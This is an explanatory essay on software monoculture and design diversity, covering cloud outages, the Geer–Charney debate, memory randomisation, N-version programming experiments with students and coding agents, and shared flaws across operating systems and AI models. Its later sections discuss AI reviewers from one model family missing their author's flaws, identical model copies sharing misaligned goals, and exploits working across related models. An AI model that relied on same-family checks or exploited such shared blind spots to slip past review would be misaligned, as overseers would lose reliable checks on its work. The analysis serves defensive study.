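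Staged releases don't help when the stages run at the same time. In 2026, Microsoft paused updates to a group of network gateways. When the pause expired on 30 September, many updates resumed almost at once and overwhelmed the control planes in 33 regions, from Chile to Korea, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Microsoft said customers could have done nothing to avoid the problem.

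### Market shares and regulators

AWS, Microsoft and Google hold nearly two-thirds of the world cloud services market, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* (2025). The market-research firm Synergy put AWS's share for the third quarter of 2025 at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Each is below the 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems.

These figures measure spending, which can understate dependence. A company that rents nothing from AWS may still have to stop work during an AWS outage if its payroll supplier relies on AWS. Cloudflare, whose failure took down sites hosted by many different companies, isn't among the three. Hosted AI models are another shared service. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that Claude, Gemini and Copilot all had outages in the first half of 2026. Market share can also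 overstate the reach of a single fault. In October 2025, most AWS customers outside Northern Virginia still had working servers.

Financial regulators have gone furthest in dealing with this dependence. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for financial firms since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology suppliers, plan how they would leave an important one, and consider before signing a contract whether they already rely on the supplier too heavily. European supervisors can also inspect suppliers they designate as critical, recommend changes, and fine those that refuse to give them information or let them in. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

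Britain's critical third parties regime gives its financial regulators similar powers to set standards, demand tests and require incident reports, but only over suppliers that the Treasury designates. The rules took effect in January 2025, and the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers when AWS failed that October. A year later, a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted services for about six hours. Haranas names HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut among the businesses affected.

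Neither law limits how many banks may use the same cloud company. Regulators are mainly trying to make a failure at the cloud company less likely and to have banks prepare for one, while the number of banks that would lose service together stays about the same. An exit plan helps if a supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but moving a bank's systems to another cloud takes months or years, so the plan won't keep payments running during an outage. For that, a bank needs a second system that is already working and doesn't depend on the first one's login service.

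## Is diversity a better defence than one well-guarded standard?

A company that keeps a second system ready has to buy it, patch it and employ people who understand it. Defenders of uniformity think the company would be more secure if it spent that money on guarding one system well. Their argument is more persuasive for problems caused by careless settings and overstretched IT departments than for flaws in the software itself. Since 1997 researchers have also tried to combine the two approaches by giving everyone the same program but arranging it differently in each machine's memory.

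### Charney's case for one platform

On 30 June 2004, Dan Geer and Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated whether an operating-system monoculture threatens security. They spoke to a few hundred system administrators and engineers at a Boston conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals.

Charney's first argument was that Windows machines already differ more than people think. Marcus Ranum had made the same point about his own computer, and saw no monoculture unless every machine had the same combination of software, settings and patches. In his speech in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Geer (2004) replied that machines don't have to be identical to form a monoculture. It exists once enough of them share a vulnerability, and people may not notice until after that has happened. The history of worms partly supports both men.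 Most Windows computers escaped WannaCry in 2017, but the worm still found hundreds of thousands with the same unpatched flaw.

Charney's second argument was against diversity as a remedy. If half the world ran Windows and half ran Linux, attackers could put an exploit for each into one program, or launch two attacks at once. That is true of attackers who can get both exploits, but those with only one would reach half as many machines as in a monoculture.

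He said attackers might not even need the second exploit, because Slammer had disrupted the Internet in 2003 by infecting less than 0.2% of its machines. He concluded that operating systems would have to diversify "not into two but into millions", as quoted in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004). A reader of the debate report by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argued that with three equally common systems, a flaw in any of them would give an attacker enough machines to flood the network, so the attacker would have about three times as many chances to find such a flaw. Ed Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote the report, agreed about flooding but thought that a mix of systems would make attacks that wipe hard disks somewhat less dangerous.

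Slammer is a good example of flooding, which harms even people whose own machines are secure. According to cdevers's notes in *USENIX '04* (2004), a Google employee in the audience said that a single attack from Windows machines could swamp Google's Unix servers, and that running several platforms hadn't helped. Geer suggested limiting how much traffic a machine can send, which would help however many operating systems were in use.

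Charney also argued that uniformity saves money. Southwest Airlines flies only Boeing 737s, so any of its pilots and mechanics can work on any of its planes. If regulators grounded the 737, the whole airline would stop, but Southwest accepts that risk for the savings. Similarly, a company with one supplier can install patches more easily and train its staff for less. Dave Aucsmith had used the airline comparison a year earlier, in his reply to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). He added that a company with two platforms would have to develop its custom applications for each. He thought companies should diversify the defences around a system, such as firewalls and antivirus software, but keep the systems themselves standard.

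The comparison works for a single company but leaves out everyone else. Travellers can cope when Southwest is grounded because other airlines fly other planes. A grounded plane also doesn't damage other planes, whereas an infected computer attacks other computers. Geer made a similar argument in reply to Charney, according to IT World Canada (2004). He said that some companies will always fail to patch and their machines will cause trouble across the Internet, so other companies should be able to protect themselves by running different software.

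### A vote for both sides

The moderator, Avi Rubin, asked each man to state his position in one sentence. Geer said that monoculture is a danger to security, and Charney said that the remedy Geer and his allies proposed would do little or nothing to make people safer. Rubin polled the audience before and after the debate. At first, most people raised their hands for Geer and only a few for Charney. By the end, Charney had gained support and Geer had lost some, but Geer still had a clear majority.

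Other accounts differ slightly. IT World Canada reports that about two-thirds favoured more diversity, while cdevers remembers that support for Geer was overwhelming and barely changed. The audience was hardly neutral, since many wore shirts with Linux logos, so the polls are weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

Felten raised his hand for both men, before and after the debate, because the two statements are compatible. A danger can be real even if the proposed remedy is poor. In a comment on Felten's report, Geer complained that Charney had in effect conceded the danger and changed the question to whether Geer had an alternative. Geer couldn't challenge him on this during the debate because the rules didn't allow the speakers to question each other.

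Felten's remedy was real competition between software makers. Attackers concentrate on popular products, which gives customers a reason to switch to rarer ones, and he suspected that a healthy market would produce enough diversity without a rule requiring it. But the market for desktop operating systems lacked that kind of competition, and Windows still dominated it two years later.

### Schneier's second thoughts

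By 2010 Bruce Schneier, who had signed the 2003 report with Geer, agreed with much of Charney's case. Schneier listed three flaws in the argument against monoculture. The first was the hidden variety that Ranum had pointed out.

The second was cost. A company that ran half its computers on Windows and half on Linux would lose the savings that come from doing everything one way, though its expenses wouldn't double, because some skills carry over. He thought a single operating system set up by experts was far more secure than two set up by administrators who knew each one less well.

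His third objection was that two systems provide very little diversity. South American farmers protect their potato crop by growing hundreds of varieties, and by that standard "two is little better than one". A mixed network could be less secure, because an attacker can enter through its weakest part. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to invest in protecting existing systems.

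Readers disputed this when Schneier republished the essay on his blog as *Software Monoculture*. Roger Wolff wrote that nobody was asking every company to run both systems. If some companies choose Windows and others Linux, enough of society should keep working when one system fails. This answers the cost objection well, since each company pays for only one set of skills. It also limits the point about the weakest part, which applies to machines that can reach one another. A hospital that runs Linux doesn't become less secure because a hospital in another city runs Windows.

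The readers reported different experiences of mixing platforms within a single company. One recalled that an antivirus program mistook a Windows system file for malware and disabled his company's Windows machines, but a few Linux and Mac computers kept the company going. Another, who said he had managed 30,000 servers, had found that a mixed company always looks after one platform well and neglects the other, and that attackers get in through the neglected one. He estimated that running both costs at least three times as much as running one. These are only anecdotes, but they are compatible, because a second platform can keep a company running when the first fails and still make break-ins easier the rest of the time.

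Ranum published a reply alongside Schneier's essay. According to Securosis, a security research firm, he argued that companies patch at different speeds, that many systems are only loosely connected or sit in "walled gardens", and that comparisons with living organisms are poor. He also said that attackers had been breaking into systems every week for 15 years and the Internet was still running. Securosis found most of these points weak but agreed with his conclusion. It thought companies had become good at recovering from attacks, and that the products of many small suppliers would have had security flaws too.

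Fifteen years of survival is reassuring about ordinary crime but is weaker evidence about sabotage, because most attackers in those years wanted to use the computers they broke into. One reader of the Securosis article noted that the dangers of monoculture might return in a war, when an enemy would want to destroy the computers.

### Settings, code and trust

Uniformity helps against some attacks and hurts against others, but both sides had been arguing about attacks in general. In October 2007 Ken Birman and Fred Schneider brought together 18 speakers, from universities, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency, to advise the Air Force on its plan for nearly identical desktop computers. Their report, submitted in 2008, divides attacks into three classes by who introduced the weakness.

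A *configuration attack* exploits a mistake an administrator or user made in setting up a machine, such as leaving a database open to the Internet with no password. A *technology attack* exploits a mistake the software's maker made in its code or design. Slammer exploited one in Microsoft's database program. A *trust attack* exploits a network designer's assumption that one machine can safely rely on another. The Morris worm did this in 1988 when it entered computers that accepted connections from their neighbours without a password.

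| Attack | Effect of making all machines alike | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | fewer mistakes, because experts choose the settings once | one approved configuration |
| Technology | one exploit works on every machine | random variation between copies; filters that slow the spread |
| Trust | no cure, but a mix of systems gives an attacker more ways in | limits on what each machine may do to the others |

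Uniformity helps against configuration attacks because settings are hard to get right. Experts can spend weeks on one configuration that everybody uses, but if thousands of machines are all configured differently, somebody will almost certainly set one up badly. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, reports that incidents fell after the Air Force required minimum security settings on every Windows machine. A government can standardise settings in this way without standardising on a single operating system. CERIAS stresses that a later government-wide rule of this kind applied only to computers running Windows, and that agencies could and should go on using other systems.

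How much this helps overall depends on how common configuration attacks are. Birman and Schneider believed they were the dominant kind, but the workshop had no data to confirm it, and they suggested that the National Security Agency probably did. They also warned that present attacks are a poor guide to future ones, because a foreign government has no reason to use a subtle exploit while easier ways in exist. They expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the Air Force had closed off those easier ways, and identical machines would then be especially vulnerable.

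Diversity can make trust attacks easier. Machines in the same office usually trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an intruder who controls one can often reach the rest. If the office runs several systems, the intruder can start with the weakest. Making every machine identical removes that choice but not the misplaced trust. Birman and Schneider recommended redesigning such networks so that each user and program has only the access it needs. They knew of no defence against trust attacks that the Air Force could simply add on.

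They advised going ahead with the uniform desktops, but moving quickly from Windows XP to Windows Vista, which had built-in random variation, and getting application makers to add the same protection. Without such steps, they saw a serious risk. They considered only desktop security, and left out both servers and the savings from easier management and training.

The workshop and Geer disagreed about whether a standard is itself a kind of monoculture. Birman and Schneider counted any successful standard as one, because attackers can exploit what the standard allows, however many companies write programs for it. Geer had rejected this idea in his speech. He attributed the recent attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, to almost everyone using the same tool to process its complicated data format. The SNMP case supports him, since different tools might not have had the same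 flaw. But using different tools doesn't protect against attacks that exploit a feature every program must include to follow the standard, such as a web browser's ability to run code from the sites it visits.

### Identical programs, different memory

*Artificial diversity* means automatically introducing random differences between copies of a program so that an exploit built for one copy fails on others. Its use against a common attack, the *buffer overflow*, shows how it works.

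A program is made up of many small routines. When it starts one, it reserves some memory for the routine's data and stores a *return address* nearby, which tells the computer where to continue when the routine finishes. If the routine copies a user's input into the reserved memory without checking its length, an input that is too long spills over and replaces the return address. An attacker can send an input that contains commands, followed by a new return address that points to them. When the routine finishes, the computer runs the attacker's commands.

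The attacker needs to know how far the reserved space is from the return address and where in memory the commands will be. If every copy of the program is identical, measurements from one machine work on every machine that runs it.

Programming languages leave many details open, such as the exact position of data in memory, and software makers normally choose one arrangement and copy it millions of times. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) proposed randomising these details in each copy. The program would still behave normally, but an attacker's measurements from one copy would not be reliable for another.

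The researchers tested this by altering GCC, a tool that translates programs into instructions a computer can run. Whenever a routine reserved more than 16 bytes of memory, the altered GCC added between 8 and 64 more, in steps of eight. A known attack on the Linux printing program then failed because the overflow no longer replaced the return address. The two programs they timed ran at practically the same speed as before. But with only eight possible sizes, an exploit that depends on the exact distance would still work on up to one copy in eight. The attacker's commands were also still at a predictable place in memory, which the researchers planned to randomise next.

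*Address space randomisation* extends the idea by making the operating system load a program's code and data at unpredictable positions. Microsoft built it into Vista for the operating system's own code. In 2006 eWeek reported that it would block most of the buffer overflow tricks used in about two-thirds of worm attacks, and described it as a way to add diversity within one operating system.

Arranging memory differently in each copy of a program largely answers Charney's remark about needing millions of operating systems. Attackers face many different arrangements, while administrators still manage one product and users learn one. But programmers find faults harder to trace when each copy is different, and programs can't share code in memory as easily.

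The protection is only probabilistic because an attacker can guess. Suppose the operating system chooses among 256 positions and an exploit works only if the attacker guesses the right one. An attacker who tries once on each of a million computers will succeed on about 3,900. An attacker can also keep trying on a single computer. If the program restarts at a new random position after every failure, 256 attempts give a 63% chance of success. If it always restarts at the same position, the attacker can rule out one position at a time and will succeed within 256 attempts.

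Having to guess slows a worm down, which gives defenders more time to respond. The number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. If its exploit had needed a guess with a 1-in-256 chance of success, and every server it crashed had restarted immediately, the number would have doubled about every 36 minutes. Administrators began blocking Slammer's messages within an hour, so they would have had a real chance of stopping it.

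Attackers can also find out the right position in memory instead of guessing it. A program's crash record may reveal how its memory was arranged. Participants at the workshop also heard how researchers had defeated one family of randomisation schemes.

A wrong guess usually crashes the program, because the computer jumps to a place that doesn't hold the attacker's commands and tries to run whatever is there. According to a speaker at the workshop, it typically stops after two to four instructions. This works very well for an ordinary office, since the intruder gets nothing and somebody has to restart a program, but much less well for an emergency call centre. In the example with a million computers, about 996,000 would escape a takeover but lose the program for a while, and an attacker who wanted only to cause an outage wouldn't have to guess at all. Birman and Schneider warned the Air Force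 about this because it needs its systems to keep working in combat.

Artificial diversity of this kind doesn't protect against flaws in a program's logic or against stolen credentials. The wp2shell exploit of 2026 made WordPress carry out one request based on its check of another, and that mistake is the same wherever the code sits in memory. The intruders who stole Microsoft's signing key in 2023 could make passes that its email service accepted as genuine, so they didn't need to tamper with any program's memory. Forrest and colleagues said from the start that they didn't expect their methods to stop attackers from hijacking a connection between two computers or exploiting the timing of two programs that use the same file.

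### When the alternatives are weaker

The other way to get diversity is for different programmers to write separate versions of a program. Chen and colleagues tested this in the simulated company network described earlier, which had three servers and ten groups of 200 office computers, each with a browser, an email program, a file-sharing program and a word processor. An outside attacker broke into a fifth of the exposed programs that had usable flaws and tried to spread from there. The researchers averaged each result over 100 runs.

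One study compared a network running one version of each application, code library and operating system with networks running ten versions of each. When every version had a 20% chance of being vulnerable and the attacker had an exploit for every flaw, the average damage was almost the same with one version or ten. As the attacker gained exploits, the damage rose gradually with ten versions but in sudden jumps with one, because each new exploit could open a large share of the machines in the uniform network.

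Diversity increased damage when it lowered quality. Ten versions that each had a 20% chance of being vulnerable led to 1.5 times as much damage as a single version with a 10% chance. The researchers consider this a realistic danger because ten versions cost more to write than one, so a supplier with a fixed budget may write each one less well.

They also report that diversity at all three levels cut the number of compromised applications by 39%. But in that comparison, each of the ten versions had a 10% chance of being vulnerable, while the single version had a 20% chance. Using ten versions of the same quality as the single one made almost no difference to the average, so the improvement seems to come almost entirely from the better software.

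Variety reduced the average damage when the attacker had a limited supply of exploits. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker two exploits for each program and varied the number of versions. Adding versions made no significant difference up to ten. Each version had a 20% chance of being vulnerable, so ten versions contained about two flawed ones, and the attacker could exploit both. With 100 versions, about 20 were flawed but the attacker could still exploit only two, so each program was directly open to attack on about 2% of machines instead of 20%. The benefit grew fastest between 20 and 60 versions.

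No market offers 20 good operating systems, and no company could maintain them. The simulation therefore supports Schneier's doubts about a second platform for this kind of attacker. The simulation also suggests why automatic variation is attractive, since a computer can produce thousands of variants of one program with almost no effort. But those variants would all keep the original program's logical flaws, whereas the simulation assumes that separately written versions can have different flaws.

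The researchers compared the influence of 14 factors in a simulation. For applications, the share of flaws that the attacker could exploit mattered most, with a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.14 for the number of versions. For operating systems, they name strict control over what each program may do as the most important factor, but in their figures it has a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.59 for the share of exploitable flaws. Reducing the share of exploitable flaws did more than adding versions in both cases, while strict control did so only for operating systems.

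All these results depend on a network layout and flaw probabilities that the researchers invented. They also assumed that nobody could break into the firewalls, and left out defenders who respond during an attack. When they let several versions share a flaw, an attacker who could already exploit everything did the same damage as before, but an attacker with fewer exploits did substantially more when there were only half as many separate flaws as versions.

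## Do independently written programs fail independently?

In the example with four platforms, an attacker had a 10% chance of breaking into each one and only a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking into all of them, assuming the four chances were independent. If one of those ten percentage points comes from a mistake that all four suppliers made, the attacker has at least a 1% chance of breaking into all four, which is 100 times higher. A small overlap in mistakes can therefore remove most of the protection against total loss, so the value of diversity depends on how often programmers who work separately make the same mistakes.

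Engineers first studied this question for accidental failures. In *N-version programming*, N teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

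This reasoning was influencing real systems by the 1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, cite the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing flaps and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. Someone had proposed buying versions by mail order from hobbyists, arguing that voting would make up for their faults. But nobody had properly tested whether independently written versions failed independently.

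Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depended on 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. An earlier experiment had used the same specification and exposed its ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all the programs.

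The researchers ran the 27 programs on another million random tests and compared their results with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed a test if any of the 241 values it calculated was wrong, even if it made the right decision about launching.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The researchers' statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

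Shared teaching doesn't explain this well, because programs from both universities failed on the same tests. Four students made the subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This oversight made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which were among the 231. Even the student who had done the most professional work on similar systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

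Voting still helped. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs from the experiment were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

Critics objected that students are not professional programmers. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suspects that the task itself was something of a worst case, because its specification often combines several conditions so that if one is true, the others don't matter. A mistake in one condition then stays hidden until all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. Unrelated mistakes can therefore make different programs fail on the same inputs.

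Experiments have found that independently written programs can fail together. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs for an aircraft's motion sensors, groups of three failed only about four times less often than single programs. In a flight-control experiment with better programs and fewer shared faults, the improvement was about 13-fold.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985). Some inputs are hard for everyone. Define the *difficulty* of an input as the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on it. If two teams work independently, the chance that both fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance has to be averaged over all inputs:

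*P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty*

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to the next. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So programs can fail together more often than they would by chance, even if their programmers never communicated.

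Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and none fail on the rest. The average program then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of inputs, or one in 200. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 of inputs, or one in 400. That is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent, which would give 0.005², or one in 40,000. Programs fail only on hard inputs, so when the first fails, the second has a 50% chance of failing too.

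Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Let *a* be the difficulty of an input for teams using method A, and *b* its difficulty for teams using method B. Then:

*P(both fail) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b*

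The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard with one method tend to be hard with the other. If they tend to be easy with the other, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the example, suppose that hard inputs also make up 1% of the total for method B, but none of them are hard for method A. Then the two programs never fail together. If half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, the programs fail together on one input in 800, which is still 50 times as often as independence predicts. They fail together less often than independence predicts only if the methods share fewer than one in 100 of their hard inputs.

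Real programs sometimes have faults that never make them fail together. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. A fault in one program could only change a particular result to a wrong 1, and a fault in another could only change it to a wrong 0, so the two faults could never produce a wrong answer at the same time. But other pairs of faults in the project coincided far more often than chance would predict, mostly because of problems in the specification.

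A buyer can't count on two programs failing together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues say that such better-than-independent failure may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, because nobody knows how to show in advance that a real pair of programs will have it. They still recommend using different methods to write the programs when the methods are equally good, since that should at least reduce the overlap in failures. A second method that produces much worse programs can cancel the benefit.

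### The experiment with AI agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and correct programs with little human help, have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave such agents the original anti-missile specification. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each model write one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million random tests.

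| | Students, 1980s | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio doesn't show that agents are more independent than students, because the one very bad program failed so often that it raised the number of shared failures expected by chance. Among the programs in any one language, the ratio was between 17 and 155.

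Most of the coincident failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too big. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. In each language, exactly 419 tests caused two or more programs to fail, so the same 419 tests probably account for nearly all of the 429.

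Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed.

Voting helped despite the shared mistake because the worst program accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Few other programs failed on the same tests, so the other two programs in its group nearly always outvoted it. But a vote can't correct the circle mistake if two of the three programs make it. The failure counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs making it. About 31% of groups would then contain at least two of those programs, close to the just under 32% that failed. The groups that failed did so on about 416 tests on average, and none failed on more than 419.

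Voting reduced failures to a third, to an average of 131 per group of three programs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average would have been about 0.3, and voting would have reduced failures more than a thousandfold.

On this task, choosing a better agent would have worked even better than voting. All 11 OpenAI Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests also passed the million random tests, so voting would not have improved on any of them. But customers often can't tell in advance which agent will do best, and voting gives some protection against a bad choice.

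The experiment covers only one task, but a broader study also found that programs tended to fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by 12 models on 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without a failed test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting gave less than 30% of that gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

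### Flaws shared by operating systems

Random tests are a poor guide to attacks because attackers choose their inputs. A mistake that appears on 419 inputs in a million might never cause harm by accident, but an attacker who knows about it can send one of those inputs every time. For security, the number of programs that share a mistake therefore matters more than how often it appears. If the circle mistake were a security flaw, one exploit would work on about 18 of the 48 programs, a susceptible fraction of 38%. That is well below the 100% of a complete monoculture, but independent mistakes would hardly ever produce so large an overlap.

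Overlaps between known security flaws are more direct evidence. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) studied whether a service could survive a break-in by running on several different operating systems. Many intrusion-tolerant designs use four servers and keep working correctly if an attacker controls one. Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006) had pointed out in *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?* that identical servers would defeat this design. If no two servers share a flaw, an attacker needs two zero-days to defeat it, and the maker may patch the first while the attacker looks for the second.

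Garcia and colleagues examined 2,270 flaws reported between 1994 and 2011 in 11 server operating systems, using the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The average flaw affected only about 1.4 of the 11 systems. Most of the overlap was between systems in the same family. Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 shared many flaws because the newer system inherited large parts of the older one. Windows shared very few with the BSD systems, a family of free operating systems related to Unix. Versions of Linux shared fewer flaws than the researchers had expected, apparently because each supplier modifies the core software.

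The overlap also depended on how people used the servers. With all the usual applications installed, 11 of the 55 pairs of systems had no flaw in common. The number rose to 21 when the researchers left out applications and counted only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network. A company can therefore reduce the overlap by removing software it doesn't need. But it has to run at least one application to provide a service, and if every server runs the same application or uses the same library, such as Log4j, a flaw there can undo the benefit of different operating systems.

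These counts could be too high, because the researchers assumed that a flaw found in two systems lets one exploit work on both, although an attacker may need to adapt it. They could also be too low, because the database contains only reported flaws and didn't always list every product affected. A study by Rajnovic, which Garcia and colleagues discuss, found that 21% of 2,356 vulnerabilities reported between 2000 and 2010 affected more than one supplier. It covered all kinds of software, so it doesn't contradict the low overlap between operating systems, but it suggests that other products may share more flaws.

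Even systems with no flaws in common may not fail independently, because the same attacker may be good at breaking all of them. Skilled attackers have the same mathematical effect as hard inputs. Suppose half of all attackers have a 19% chance of finding an exploit for any given platform, and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker breaks all four platforms is about 1 in 1,500, compared with 1 in 10,000 if every attacker had a 10% chance. An AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in all kinds of software would increase this effect.

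### One model family as author, reviewer and tester

Software companies also rely on independence within a single project. One person writes the code, another reviews it and a third tries to break it, each hopefully noticing what the others missed. AI models can now do all three jobs. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that if the models belong to one family, the reviewer and the tester may miss the flaws that the model writing the code tends to produce.

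A model learns from its training data what normal code looks like. If an insecure pattern was common in that data, the model is likely to write it and unlikely to flag it. Suppose a model was trained on many programs that check whether a user is logged in but not whether the requested file belongs to that user. It may write a program with this flaw, approve it in a review, and omit a test in which one user requests another's file.

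The formula for two methods applies here too. One difficulty is the chance that the author makes a certain kind of mistake on a task, and the other is the chance that the reviewer misses it. If both are high on the same tasks, the covariance is positive and more flaws get through. Ghanem proposes to measure this with a *coincident-failure ratio*:

*ρ = share of programs with a flaw that the reviewer misses ÷ (author's flaw rate × reviewer's usual miss rate)*

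The reviewer's usual miss rate is measured on flaws planted by someone other than the program's author. Suppose the author is a model that makes a flaw in 10% of its programs, and the reviewer misses 20% of planted flaws. If they fail independently, 2% of programs will have a flaw that gets past the reviewer. If the actual rate is 6%, the ratio of actual to expected, *ρ*, is 3, so the reviewer misses the author's flaws three times as often as planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the reviewer catches this author's flaws more often than planted ones.

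Ghanem hypothesizes that models from one family fail together in all three roles. He describes this as untested and reports no experiment of his own. The studies by Ron, Nogueira and their colleagues are consistent with his hypothesis, but they compared programs that did the same job, not an author with a reviewer.

A high ratio would also not be enough to show that shared training is the cause. A good author avoids easy mistakes, so the flaws that remain may be hard for any reviewer to spot. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same flawed programs to reviewers from the author's own model family and to equally capable reviewers from other families. Ghanem's proposed test includes both kinds of pairing, along with conventional checking tools.

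Those tools can supply some of the missing independence. A program that watches for memory errors, or one that checks a mathematical proof, doesn't depend on what a language model has learned to treat as normal. But such tools can only detect the faults they were built to find, or violations of a written requirement. If the specification omits the rule that users may open only their own files, a proof that the program meets the specification would not reveal that users can open other people's files.

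Using a reviewer from another company may help less than it seems to. Standards for independent checking require reviewers to have separate staff, management and budgets, but two companies can meet these conditions while licensing the same model. Different suppliers may also have trained their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem therefore recommends measuring the ratio for each pair of models and each kind of flaw, and again whenever either model changes.

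## Do different AI models share the same weaknesses?

Two AI models may be identical copies, relatives that descend from a common parent or teacher, or the work of separate developers. An exploit for one will very probably work on an identical copy, and is much less likely to work on a model from a separate developer. Brand names don't reliably show how two models are related. On one large set of test questions, a Google model and a model from the software company Writer each got about 22% of the questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim, Garg and colleagues, who reported this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

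### What the models have in common

Identical copies of a model share everything in their weights, including any misaligned goals. They may still respond differently to the same malicious input, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and each company adds its own instructions and filters. These differences can reduce the fraction of copies that are susceptible without removing the flaw, just as firewalls kept WannaCry out of many Windows networks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn companies about "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this danger.

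Related models share fewer weaknesses than identical copies do. A model made by training published weights a little further keeps most of what the original learned. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so it passes on behaviour instead of weights. Some models are made both ways. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1 model, so those versions build on Alibaba's or Meta's weights and also pick up some of R1's behaviour.

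Models from separate developers have different weights, but their training data overlap and their designs and training methods are similar. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically when shared data lead to shared failures. Some errors come from random choices during training, and retraining with different choices may remove them. Others occur because the data lack the relevant examples, so every model trained on those data is likely to fail.

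Suppose one job applicant in 1,000 has an unusual but excellent background, and a company trains its hiring models on data from 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody with that background. If so, every model the company trains on them may reject such people. With data on 5,000 applicants, the chance drops to 0.7%. The theory covers simple yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't measure how often this happens with chatbots.

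Experiments suggest that shared training data leads to shared failures more consistently than a shared model does. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided the rate at which every system in a group fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Ghanem's ratio for code reviewers has the same form. On three datasets about people, training the systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. To the researchers' surprise, building them on the same general-purpose model did not always raise it. The result depended on how they adapted the model to each task. Training only a simple final layer made the systems fail the same people more often than retraining the whole model did.

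### How many attacks does it take?

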